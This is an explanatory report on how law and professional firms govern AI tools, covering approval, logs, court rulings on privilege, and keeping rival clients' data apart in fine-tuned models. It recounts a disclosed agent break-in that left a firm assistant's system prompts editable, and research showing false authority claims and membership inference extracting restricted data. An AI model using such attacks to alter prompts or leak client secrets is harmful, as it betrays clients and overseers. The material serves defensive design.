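The New York document is 96 pages long, and its commentary has about twelve pages on supervision, three on confidentiality and one on conflicts of interest. That leaves little room for how a search tool should maintain a barrier between two clients, so a firm will have to work out much of that itself. The guidelines are closer to advice on how lawyers can meet their existing duties. They don't amend the state's professional conduct rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) points out. The state bar's April 2024 guidelines were also mainly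 a reminder of existing obligations, according to Esquire Solutions' *New York's Legal Leaders Issue AI Ethics Guidelines* (2024).

### Slow approval and light approval

Central approval can become a bottleneck. Suppose 20 practice groups each propose four tools a month and the central team can review 60. The backlog grows by 20 a month, so after six months 120 tools are waiting and a new proposal takes two months to reach a reviewer. A tax lawyer with a filing deadline won't wait that long and may paste the client's figures into a public chatbot instead.

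Fraunhofer's experience suggests that speed matters. The models it wanted became available on Microsoft's cloud in May 2023, and FhGenie went live at the end of June. More than 6,000 people tried it in the first week. Whenever ChatGPT gained a new feature, users asked whether FhGenie would get it too. A firm's staff will also compare its platform with the tools they have at home, and some will use whichever is better.

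Approving everything quickly creates a different problem, because the firm then has many agents to review. HRD's *McKinsey trials AI-led job interviews as 20,000 AI agents reshape its workforce* shows the scale in its title. Reviewing 20,000 agents for one hour each would take about eleven full-time reviewers a year, and by then many of the agents would be running on newer models. Some may be little more than saved instructions and need only a quick look, but the firm has to know which ones those are.

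The platform can do part of the review automatically. It can block the publication of an assistant whose instructions contain a client's name, or an agent that requests permission to email outsiders, until a person has looked at it. It can also withdraw tools that nobody has used for three months. Reviewers would then have more time for agents with broad access and for collections drawn from many clients. Automatic checks will miss some things, such as a deal that is described but not named.

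Approving a tool also does little good if someone can change it afterwards. In March 2026 the security start-up Codewall disclosed that its AI agent had broken into Lilli. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the flaw had left 95 system prompts open to editing, so an attacker could have silently changed how Lilli answered every McKinsey employee. The same kind of change to the tax group's assistant could make it omit a warning from every memo. To prevent this, a firm could keep the approved instructions in a separate system and have the platform compare its working copy with them before each use.

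### Logs that supervisors need and thieves want

Lawyers can't supervise an AI tool properly without some record of what it did. Firms with rival clients also have reason to keep one because they may have to prove that an information barrier works, as KPMG had to in the Prince Jefri case. If a firm's platform logs every document it supplies, the firm could at least show that no search by the mergers team had returned a file from the other side of the barrier.

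But a full log also contains the secrets. Lawyers' questions can be more revealing than the documents, because they show what the client is worried about. The break-in at McKinsey exposed more than 46 million chat logs, according to The Stack. McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours, and its investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

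Checking the logs can also weaken the separation between client teams. A compliance officer who reads the chats of the teams advising two rival bidders sees both clients' secrets, which no one on either team may do. The firm could assign different reviewers to the two teams' logs, or use software to look for unusual activity and show a person only the entries it flags.

Firms can also record less. For most requests, a log could list the user, the matter, the tool and the reference numbers of the documents, without the question or the answer. The firm could keep this short record for as long as the barrier lasts and delete the full text of the question and answer after 30 days, unless a court order or a professional rule requires the firm to keep it. If someone complained after two months, the firm could still prove which files the tax assistant had read, but not what the assistant had told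 the lawyer about them, unless she had saved the answer in the deal folder.

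## Does sending client material to an AI provider end confidentiality or privilege?

An opponent in court would want a log of the questions lawyers asked an AI model, and might argue that the firm lost any right to withhold them when it sent them to the provider. If courts accepted that argument, even a strict contract with the provider could not protect a client's legal advice, and firms would have a strong reason to run their own models.

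American law divides legal privilege into two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on a witness's weak points.

In February 2026, courts began to rule on how using AI affects confidentiality and privilege. The main rulings concern people who used AI tools on their own, rather than through a platform managed by a law firm.

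### A defendant's reports written with Claude

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a criminal investigation. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. Before the indictment, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on the facts, the law and his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to, but he later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents from his home, and he claimed privilege over them.

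In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim that his chats with Claude were privileged, ruling on 10 February 2026 and giving written reasons a week later. He thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat attorney-client privilege. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train Claude on what users typed and pass it to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Whether Heppner had used Claude to obtain legal advice was a closer question, but the judge concluded that he had not, and Claude's own responses disclaim the ability to give such advice.

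Rakoff also refused work-product protection because the lawyers had not requested the reports, which did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. He openly disagreed with a 2021 ruling from the same district that had protected a party's own material.

Two of Judge Rakoff's side remarks matter more to law firms than the result does. The first is that Claude might arguably have acted as the lawyers' agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Rakoff cited *Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant who worked for a law firm. This remark helps firms, but it is far from a ruling in their favour.

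The other remark, in a footnote, is less welcome. Heppner's lawyer had suggested in passing that the chats contained information from Heppner's legal team. Rakoff answered that if any of this information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege when he typed it into Claude, because telling Anthropic was no different from telling any other outsider. That reasoning could apply to every outside AI provider, whatever its contract. But Rakoff added that the privacy policy gave Heppner no reason to expect secrecy, a point that a stricter contract would weaken. It is unclear whether he would have found waiver without that point.

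The footnote also means that a client can lose privilege in a firm's advice by pasting it into a personal chatbot account, however secure the firm's own system is. Firms can at least warn clients about this when they send the advice.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that commentators overstate the decision when they say AI use automatically waives privilege. That seems right, but a business account doesn't remove the risk by itself. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* notes that enterprise versions may also contain the kind of disclosure terms Rakoff relied on. A clause that lets the provider obey a subpoena is probably harmless, since email companies have to obey subpoenas too. A clause that lets the provider disclose client text in a dispute without a subpoena is more dangerous, and a firm should try to have it removed.

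Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, argued in an April 2026 article that Rakoff's ruling was wrong about privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling against their criticism. Rakoff had already answered the argument that Claude is just software, like a cloud word processor. He said that using a word processor doesn't make a text privileged, and that privilege requires a trusting human relationship.

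This argument works well against Heppner, who was talking to Claude rather than to his lawyers, but less well against a law firm. A letter of advice comes from a trusting human relationship before anyone uploads it, so the firm is asking to keep a privilege it already has.

### Why work product is harder to lose

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused a company's request for all documents and information about its opponent's use of AI tools in their case. The case was *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a race-discrimination lawsuit in which Sohyon Warner was representing herself against the company.

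Patti's first reason was that Gilbarco had filed its request 18 days after the deadline for collecting evidence. He also held that, even if the request had been on time, the information was not relevant enough and work-product protection covered it. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons" and that Warner had not waived the protection by using one. He did not examine ChatGPT's terms. The ruling supports AI users, but Patti would have reached the same result without his reasoning on waiver.

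The two protections have different waiver rules because they serve different purposes. Attorney-client privilege lets clients speak freely to their lawyers and depends on secrecy, so telling an outsider generally ends it. Work-product protection stops one side from obtaining the other side's preparation. If a litigation team shows its notes on a hostile witness to a friendly expert, the notes are less secret, but the opponent is no more likely to see them. Under the precedents Patti cited, a party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to let an adversary obtain it.

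An AI provider usually isn't an adversary, but it might be if the firm is suing it. A firm with a case against Google should therefore be careful about putting its trial strategy into Gemini.

Seven weeks later, the US District Court for the District of Colorado decided *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan, who was also representing himself, had sued V2X for discrimination and was using an AI tool that he did not want to name. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that the federal civil rule protects material a party prepares for a lawsuit, even if the party has no lawyer and uses AI. She accepted that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' data for training, but did not think this automatically waived the protection. She pointed out that Gmail users have not given up all their privacy even though Google can access millions of emails.

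She gave two reasons for not following *Heppner*. It was a criminal case, so the civil rule did not apply there, and Heppner had acted independently of his lawyer, whereas Morgan represented himself.

Rakoff held that the reports had never qualified for work-product protection, not that Heppner had waived it. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using public AI tools waives this protection, but the disagreement is narrower. A lawyer's own prompts about a lawsuit would have a good chance of qualifying even under Rakoff's test, because a lawyer wrote them.

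*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two June decisions in which state courts protected litigants' AI records. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the Texas Business Court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a litigant who had lawyers. The judge still ordered the litigant to hand over pages that were not genuine work product and to identify every document from the other side that had gone into ChatGPT. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York trial court blocked the plaintiffs' subpoena to OpenAI for the entire account of a man who was representing himself.

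Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the lone outlier and write that all four civil decisions distinguish it because Heppner acted apart from his lawyers. That isn't true of *Warner*, which doesn't mention *Heppner* and predates Rakoff's written opinion. The distinction also doesn't explain *Tate* very well, since that litigant had lawyers too. The wording of the Texas rule, which protects material prepared "by or for a party", was probably more important.

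Work-product protection is also little help for much of what professional firms do. A litigation team can rely on it, but a mergers lawyer who uploads advice on a takeover usually can't, because the advice wasn't prepared for a lawsuit. If uploading the advice ended attorney-client privilege, it would then usually have neither protection. Most accounting and consulting work has neither to begin with.

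Accountants and consultants who testify as experts may have to disclose their prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2 December 2026) describes a case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose the documents she reviewed. A federal judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and US rules require experts to disclose that basis. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts. A firm that normally deletes prompts after 30 days would need an exception for expert work.

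### Using AI on an opponent's documents

In a lawsuit, each side also receives confidential documents from the other, usually under a protective order, in which the court limits what the recipients may do with them. Judges have been much stricter about uploading these documents to an AI provider than about uploading a party's own notes.

Berman (2025), in *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")*, describes an order that Patti had made in *Warner* the previous October. Gilbarco was reluctant to give Warner some personnel records because she might upload them to an AI platform, and Patti barred uploading any document marked confidential to "any AI platform". Berman thinks this was very likely justified on the facts, and guesses that a person without a lawyer would be using a cheap or free tool. But many legal products, such as Lexis and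 Westlaw, protect what users upload, and an order this broad would rule them out too.

Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, reports an order that barred the use of open-loop AI tools with any material exchanged in the case, confidential or not, but left room for secure, closed-loop tools. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* predicts that rulings like *Jeffries* and *Morgan* will guide parties, who used to negotiate these terms between themselves.

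The most useful wording is in *Morgan*, where the judge wrote her own conditions for using AI on confidential documents. Morgan wanted to allow AI tools that ran in a "closed-circuit environment", but the judge thought this addressed hackers rather than what AI companies do with data. She thought V2X's proposal followed its own contracts with AI providers.

| Condition in *Morgan* | What a firm would need to check |
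|---|---|
| The contract bars the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model" | Whether the ban covers every product the firm uses, including trial features |
| The provider may disclose inputs to a third party only where this is essential to delivering the service | Which subcontractors see the text, and whether the service could run without them |
| Those third parties have obligations at least as protective as the court's order | The provider's contracts with its subcontractors |
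| The user can have all confidential information deleted on request | Whether deletion covers logs and backups, and what happens if another court forbids it |
| The user keeps written documentation of these protections | Whether someone has saved a dated copy of the terms |

The first condition could bar the provider from storing inputs at all, or only from storing them for training. The second reading seems better, because a right to have data deleted would be almost pointless if the provider never stored any. An account with 30-day log retention would meet the condition only on the second reading.

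The judge also gave Morgan ten days to name any AI platform he had used on V2X's confidential information. Morgan had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy, and the judge thought V2X was entitled to know where its documents had gone.

She admitted that her conditions would, for now, rule out most if not all free and cheap AI tools for confidential documents, and that this "disadvantages pro se litigants" (people without lawyers). Suitable accounts may be available only to organisations or cost more than an individual can afford. In a footnote, she asked how such people would keep up with large firms that spend heavily on AI, but she did not answer.

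She tried to limit the damage by warning both sides against marking too many documents confidential and by leaving Morgan free to use AI on documents not marked confidential. But in a discrimination case, the confidential personnel files may be the documents he most needs help with. Morgan said the opposing law firm had its own AI system.

A large firm can probably meet these conditions, but keeping track of them is difficult because the firm may have hundreds of lawsuits under different orders. One order might forbid using AI on confidential documents while another allows it under a suitable contract, so the firm has to record these rules for each matter, as it does with its clients' own limits on AI.

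### The UK tribunal and "open source" ChatGPT

The British authority lawyers cite most is a remark by the Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), also known as UKUT 81 or *Munir*. The tribunal had asked Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser and solicitor, to explain why his grounds of appeal cited a case that did not exist. When questioned, he said he had put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and had uploaded Home Office decision letters to get summaries. The judgment does not record what kind of account he had or its terms.

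The judges observed that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They accepted "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot for summarising documents.

According to Osborne Clarke, this was the first time an English court or tribunal had commented directly on privilege and AI tools. It was only a passing remark, because the hearings were about false citations and poor supervision, and nobody was asking to see the uploaded documents. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Fields points out that no party argued the question, no one gave evidence about the technology, and the High Court doesn't have to follow the remark. But it has had more influence than its legal status would suggest. The judges repeated it in their conclusions, and the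 barristers' regulator and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, have cited it in their material on AI.

The tribunal's term "open source" is technically wrong for ChatGPT. The Law Gazette explains that open-source software has published code that anyone may inspect, change and reuse, and suggests reading the tribunal's phrase as "public/consumer AI tools". An open-weight model on a firm's own server is much closer to open source, and the firm can use it without sending client documents to anyone outside.

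Uploading a document to ChatGPT also differs from publishing it, because the text goes to OpenAI rather than to a searchable public web page. Strangers might see it later because of a software bug, a shared link or training, but that may never happen.

Copilot doesn't keep documents inside the firm either. Fields notes that it processes them on cloud computers the firm doesn't control, and that the real protection is Microsoft's contract with business customers. Microsoft also offers Copilot to consumers, so a lawyer can't tell from the name alone whether the product is safe.

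Fields also rejects the popular defence of uploading that AI systems turn text into numbers no human can read. Researchers have recovered names, dates and financial details from such numbers. An intruder might not need to do this, because many AI services keep the chat history in readable form.

Much of the tribunal's warning is still sound. A solicitor who sends a client's letter to a company that may keep it, read it or train on it has given the letter to a third party. Without the client's authorisation, this is likely to breach the strict English duty of confidentiality, even if nobody else ever sees the letter. The data-protection problem is also serious, because an asylum decision may describe the persecution a client fled.

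The remark about privilege is harder to defend. A Home Office decision letter comes from the client's opponent, so it was never a confidential communication with the client's lawyer. Mohammed's emails to clients might well have been privileged, but privilege belongs to the client, and a solicitor probably cannot waive it by asking a chatbot to improve the wording. A court might still find that the emails had lost the confidentiality that privilege depends on.

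Fields suggests that lawyers never upload a client's document if the provider reserves the right to let a human see it, whether for training, safety reviews or sharing. This rule is safe but probably stricter than the courts require. OpenAI's business terms allow some authorised employees to access customers' data, so a firm that applied the rule literally might have to give up many ordinary business accounts.

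### What an appeals court would have to decide

The American rulings all come from trial courts, and the tribunal's comment on privilege was not part of its decision. None of them settles what happens when a lawyer uses the firm's own AI account under a contract that forbids training and limits disclosure. Even if Heppner appealed Rakoff's ruling, the case would still be about a client who used a public tool without his lawyers' knowledge.

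A better test case would involve a lawyer who uploads a letter of advice about a takeover to a contract-bound tool when nobody expects a lawsuit, so the lawyer cannot rely on work-product protection. Two years later, a shareholder sues, demands the prompts and answers, and argues that the upload waived attorney-client privilege. The appeals court would have to decide whether the provider was an outsider or more like a copy shop that handles documents for the firm. It might also have to decide whether 30 days of storage, or a safety review by the provider's staff, matters.

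Firms could rely on a good contract with much more confidence if the court upheld the privilege, but would have to keep their most sensitive advice on machines they control if it found a waiver. Either way, the ruling would bind only the courts below it, and England would need its own decision, preferably from a court that had heard evidence about what happens to an uploaded document.

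## Can a model trained on client files be shared inside the firm?

A firm that runs its own model, perhaps because it fears that a court will treat uploading files to an outside service as a waiver of privilege, can also fine-tune the model on its archive. The tuned model might draft a share purchase agreement much as the firm's best partners do. It might also contain the terms of deals that most staff are not allowed to know about, and those terms could reach the wrong colleague without leaving the firm.

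### How client facts end up in the weights

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each next token in a document, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Suppose a file says that a client will pay up to £42 a share for a target. After several passes through the file, the model gives "42" a much higher probability after similar words, and a colleague who asks it to complete a sentence about the bid may get the exact figure.

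A model can also reveal a secret without copying any text. In *Position*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn that tuned models can disclose restricted material in paraphrase. If 60 files show that one client always gives way on warranties in the last week of negotiations, the model might advise a rival's lawyers to wait until then, and a search for copied sentences would not detect the disclosure.

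An employee could learn confidential information from a shared model by accident, as in one of the Microsoft examples, where someone outside human resources uses a model tuned on confidential pay policies. The researchers also cite earlier work in which larger models and larger training sets led to more memorisation.

### How much a tuned model remembers

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tuned four open-weight models on web pages from 21 sites, with ten passes through each page. It then gave each model the first half of a page and measured how well the model predicted the second half, using perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. A perplexity of 2 means the predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

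On pages from its own training data, the Mistral model had a perplexity of 1.4, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 71 per cent (1 divided by 1.4). When the researchers retrained the model without certain pages, its perplexity on those pages was 15.4, or a probability of about 6 per cent. The other three models showed the same pattern. A perplexity of 1.4 means the model has nearly memorised the page, although a firm that made fewer training passes over its files would probably see less memorisation.

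In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on five public datasets, with a separate adapter for each subject area. They then ran membership inference attacks, which use a model's predictions to guess whether a particular text was in its training data. On four of the datasets, average scores ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, where 0.5 means pure guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation of training texts from other texts.

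The attacks may have succeeded partly because the comparison texts covered other subjects. The fifth dataset is a harder test because its ten groups all contain similar medical questions. Against Llama, the simplest attack scored 0.81 on this dataset, but the best one still scored 1.00. It found 98 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others.

Jayaraman and colleagues wanted high scores because they confirm that each adapter holds its own area's data, but such scores are less welcome to a firm that hopes to share a tuned model. The attacker must already have the text and usually needs to see the model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. The attack can therefore confirm that the model was trained on a text, but it doesn't reveal text the attacker lacks. Even so, an adviser to a rival bidder who had obtained a leaked draft could confirm that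 the firm had worked on the deal.

Neither experiment measured how often an ordinary user would extract a client's secret by chatting with the model. Both used small models and public text, so a firm can't infer its own leak rate from their results.

### Why filters and noise don't separate clients

A firm can remove names and account numbers from its files before training, which helps protect personal data but may not disguise an unusual deal. It can also delete repeated passages, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times.

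However, the same secret tends to appear in several documents, worded differently. A takeover price may be in the board paper, the draft offer and 40 emails. *DOMBA* (2025), by Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, argues that methods for limiting exposure are ineffective on access-controlled data because the sensitive information appears in many training examples.

Filters on the model's answers also can't trace an answer to its source documents, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, so they can't check whether the user is allowed to see it. A filter can recognise the format of a passport or bank account number, but "£42 a share" looks the same whether it comes from a public announcement or a rival's file.

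Differential privacy is more rigorous. The training software limits the influence of each document and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be much the same whether or not any one document was in the training set. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much difference may remain. For two training sets D and D′ that differ by one document, and any set S of possible models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

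With ε = 0.1, one document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. But if a client has 60 documents in the training set, the limit for all of them together is e^(60 × 0.1) = e^6, or about 403. The real leak may be much smaller, but the firm can no longer promise that. To protect the whole file as strongly as it protected one document, the firm would have to reduce ε to about 0.0017, which requires far more noise. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting large groups of records in this way makes the model too poor for real use.

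### Microsoft's rule for tuned models

Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a person may use a tuned model only if they are allowed to open every document in its training set. The rule still works even if the model memorises everything, because a user who is allowed to open all 180 documents used to train a model learns nothing forbidden when it reproduces one of them.

A firm can apply the rule by drawing a graph with its documents on one side and its groups of staff on the other. A line connects a document to a group if the group is on the document's access control list. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of groups in which every group has a line to every document. The firm can train a model on the documents in any biclique and share it with the groups in that biclique, because those groups can already access all of those documents.

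A large firm will have many bicliques, each made up of a group of people and a set of documents that all of them may open. A model for the whole firm can learn only from documents that everybody may open, which leaves out most of the specialised work. Training a model on more documents usually means fewer people can use it.

The Microsoft researchers score each candidate by multiplying its number of documents by its number of groups. Finding the highest score of all can take too much computing in a large organisation, so they use a shortcut:

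1. Take each distinct access control list in turn.
2. Collect every document that all the groups on the list may open.
3. Add any other group that may open all of those documents.
4. Discard the candidate if it has too few groups or too few documents.
5. Choose the highest score among those that remain.

The shortcut is likely to find the best candidate when a few access lists govern most of the documents. Microsoft uses an initial version of it in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large customers fine-tune models on their own documents.

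### Two rival deal teams

Suppose a firm has a tax group and two deal teams, A and B, which advise rival bidders. It has 100 documents that everyone may open, 80 deal templates for both deal teams, 40 memos for the tax group, 60 client files for team A and 60 for team B. The shortcut produces five candidates.

| Who may use the model | Training documents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, A and B | 100 open documents | 100 × 3 = 300 |
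| A and B | 100 open documents and 80 templates | 180 × 2 = 360 |
| A | The same 180 and A's 60 client files | 240 × 1 = 240 |
| B | The same 180 and B's 60 client files | 240 × 1 = 240 |
| Tax | 100 open documents and 40 tax memos | 140 × 1 = 140 |

The model for both deal teams scores highest, and it contains neither client's files. This seems sensible, since the teams probably want help with drafting more than a model that contains the details of one deal. But the score doesn't always favour shared material. If team A had 200 client files instead of 60, a model for A alone would score highest, at 380. It would contain A's secrets, and nobody in team B could use it.

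The minimum sizes in step 4 also affect which models remain. If the firm requires at least three groups, only the firm-wide model remains. If it requires at least 200 documents, only the models for A alone and B alone remain.

The score also depends on whether the firm counts groups or people. If it counts people, and the tax group has 200 members and each deal team has ten, the firm-wide model scores 100 × 220 = 22,000 and the deal model 180 × 20 = 3,600. Bhatt and colleagues suggest the score could be extended to give some users or documents extra weight. The score measures coverage rather than usefulness, so the tax group might value its low-scoring model most. An administrator can instead name a group and train on everything that group may open.

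A permitted user can still pass on the model's output. If a lawyer in team A uses the team's model to write to someone outside the firm, the draft could contain a fact the recipient shouldn't see. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the rule to everyone in the exchange, as they do for document search. If no tuned model meets the rule for all of them, the system should use a general public model instead.

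### One adapter for each group

A firm can follow the rule by leaving one base model unchanged and training a separate adapter on each group's documents, so it doesn't have to run a complete model for each group. Fleshman and colleagues did this, and they mention law firms as one kind of organisation that might need it. When a user asks a question, the software picks the most relevant adapter from those the user has permission to use.

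In the experiment, each of the 21 websites represented one access group. The four models completed pages with perplexities between 1.9 and 4.2 when the software could choose from all the adapters, and between 15.2 and 68.0 when it could not use the adapter for the page's own site.

This separation holds even if the model ignores its instructions, because the restricted weights aren't used to calculate the answer, so no prompt can extract anything from them. Jayaraman and colleagues prove this formally for their own system, assuming users can't alter their recorded permissions. The firm must also train each adapter on the right documents, because a team B file used to train team A's adapter would be available to all of team A.

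The selector, which chooses between adapters, also needs care. The one Fleshman and colleagues built picked the right adapter 69 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A wrong choice among permitted adapters only makes the answer worse. But the researchers fitted the selector on samples from every group, and *SEQR* (2025) warns that attackers may be able to learn about protected data from a selector trained across barriers. It studies selectors that avoid such training by measuring how strongly each adapter reacts to the question.

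Most professionals work on several matters at once, which is harder to handle. When Jayaraman and colleagues switched on several adapters together, the adapters interfered with each other, and performance collapsed with more than two. Merging adapters in advance worked better for larger numbers of adapters but still reduced quality. Training a new adapter on each combination of subject areas worked best. In a test of Llama on factual questions, with two subject areas per user, the right combined adapter scored 59 percentage points higher than the wrong one in word-for-word accuracy. The gap was 20 points with two adapters switched on together and 18 with merged adapters.

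Ten matters would allow 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 different adapters, one for each possible combination of matters. A firm would need only the adapters that match somebody's actual work, but each would take time to train and would have to change whenever someone joined or left a matter.

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a separate adapter for each access-controlled dataset. It picks several adapters based on the user's permissions and how similar the question is to each adapter's training documents. In tests on two datasets, it matched or beat other ways of mixing adapters. To compare questions with documents, it stores numerical representations of the training documents alongside the adapters, so a firm would have to protect these representations too.

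*DOMBA* instead combines the predictions of two models trained on documents from different access levels, using an average that stays close to the lower of the two probabilities, such as the harmonic mean. Suppose a model trained on A's files gives "42" a probability of 0.9, while a model trained without them gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.45, but the harmonic mean is about 0.002, so the combined system would hardly ever produce the figure. This puts a mathematical limit on leaks, but the restricted weights still contribute to the answer. A secret that appeared in both models' training data, such as the target's unpublished profits in both bidders' files, could still leak.

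Nobody seems to have tried any of these designs at the scale of a large professional firm. The largest adapter experiment described here used 21 groups, and Jayaraman and colleagues report problems beyond a handful of areas per user. A firm with 500 clients and ten matters per client would need 5,000 adapters to have one for each matter. It would more likely train a few adapters on shared material and leave out individual client files.

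### Teaching one model to respect roles

A single model that gave each user only the information they may see would be much easier to run. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues tried to train one in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025). They invented organisations with 20 roles, from chief executive to junior staff, and trained models on requests labelled with the requester's role. Some models only classified requests as allowed or not allowed, while others wrote the answer or refused. Each test set had 1,000 requests, half of which the model was supposed to refuse.

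The most accurate model on each of the two kinds of test data made the right decision about 90 per cent of the time. But these models wrongly allowed 19 per cent of forbidden requests on one kind of data and 25 per cent on the other. Models that wrote answers did worse, wrongly allowing between 24 and 50 per cent. Almost every model that only made the decision rejected nearly all requests from made-up outsiders. These models struggled more with real employees who asked for another role's information, and such requests are also the main danger in a firm with rival clients.

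False claims of authority, such as a user writing that they were the chief executive, worked fairly often. One model resisted only 70 per cent of these attempts, but 87 per cent after training on examples of them.

The test data makes these numbers hard to apply to client files. For one version, the researchers sorted ordinary questions into clusters and assigned the clusters to roles, so some boundaries may have been arbitrary. A real barrier might be easier to recognise. But the roles also form a hierarchy in which managers inherit access from the people below them. A head of mergers who supervises teams A and B would inherit access to both clients' secrets, which an information barrier may exist to prevent.

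Two 2026 papers by overlapping groups of researchers describe methods that change a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, without changing its weights. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) first record typical activations for each department. The system then allows a request if its activations are close to those of the user's department and refuses it if they are very far away. If they fall in between, the system shifts them towards the user's department and away from the others.

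*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small set of extra numbers for each permission level. These shift the model's activations in a few directions that matter for permissions. The paper tests this on medical-system records with four roles and four permission levels for each role. The model received the whole record in its prompt and had to leave out whatever the user was not allowed to see.

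| Method | Test set | Failures on ordinary requests | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almheiri and colleagues, most accurate models | 1,000 requests, 20 roles | 19 and 25 per cent of forbidden requests allowed | 13 per cent of false claims succeeded, after special training of one model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Part of a set of 11,000 synthetic questions, five departments | 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, by a count of restricted terms | 8 to 10 per cent |
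| Sun and colleagues, better version | About 16,000 documents, four roles | 0 per cent on Llama, 2.5 per cent on Qwen | 1 per cent on Llama |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A count of restricted terms, for example, could miss a paraphrase. But within each test, the activation methods did better than written rules. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 28 to 31 per cent of the time when a system prompt stated the access rules. In the medical test, with such a prompt, Llama still leaked in 9 per cent of cases and Qwen in 42 per cent.

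Neither activation method dealt with a model tuned on the secret files, so the results don't show whether either could keep such a model from revealing client facts stored in its weights. Sun and colleagues say that their method offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls rather than replace them. At a leak rate of 1 per cent, a firm whose staff made 20,000 requests a year for restricted material would have about 200 leaks.

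Of these designs, only those that keep restricted weights out of the computation can guarantee separation, and only if the permissions are set correctly. Role training and activation steering only make leaks rarer. The 2026 paper *No More, No Less* similarly distinguishes reducing what a model can compute for a given user from training it to deny access.

A separate check can still improve on a model's own judgment. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues asked models to write database queries under access rules for particular tables and columns. Refusals became more precise when a second step compared each query with the rules. Written advice is harder to check because it doesn't list the client files that influenced it, whereas a query names the tables it uses.

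### Permission to read and permission to train

The Microsoft rule covers only who may open a document, not whether the client has agreed to training. If lawyers made the 80 deal templates from past clients' agreements, the firm might lack consent to train on some of them even if both teams can open every one.

The firm should therefore remove documents it isn't allowed to reuse before it looks for a biclique. If it had the necessary consent for only 50 of the templates, the deal model would have 150 documents and score 300, the same as the firm-wide model. The firm would then choose between them based on what it wanted the model to do.

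Careless permissions cause a similar problem. If a firm leaves ordinary matters open to all staff, a model trained on all of them satisfies the rule, even though it contains hundreds of clients' secrets. Most staff would never have opened those files, but the model could now reveal facts from them in answer to an unrelated question. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and that someone must find and correct the errors. A firm should probably do that before training, when fixing an error only requires changing a setting.

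Permissions can also change after a model is trained. Suppose the client behind one of the deal model's templates becomes involved in the contest, and the firm closes that template to team B. Closing it doesn't remove it from the model's weights, so the firm has to withdraw the model from team B at once or break the rule. It can then leave the old model with team A alone, which scores 180 × 1 = 180, or train a new one for both teams on the other 179 documents, which scores 179 × 2 = 358. The new model is hardly worse, but team B has to work without it until training finishes.

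Changes in staff are simpler, because a lawyer who moves from team A to the tax group loses access to A's model along with A's files, as long as the platform checks permissions for both. The firm needs to keep a permanent list of the documents each model was trained on and compare it with current permissions before each use. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing permissions to future work.

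### Removing a client from the weights

A client that leaves the firm or withdraws its consent may want its information removed from the model. Researchers can edit individual facts in a model's weights, but Fleshman and colleagues note that these edits aren't guaranteed to remove a training example completely. The model might no longer give the price per share in a takeover bid, but a user could still calculate it by asking for the bid's total value and the number of shares.

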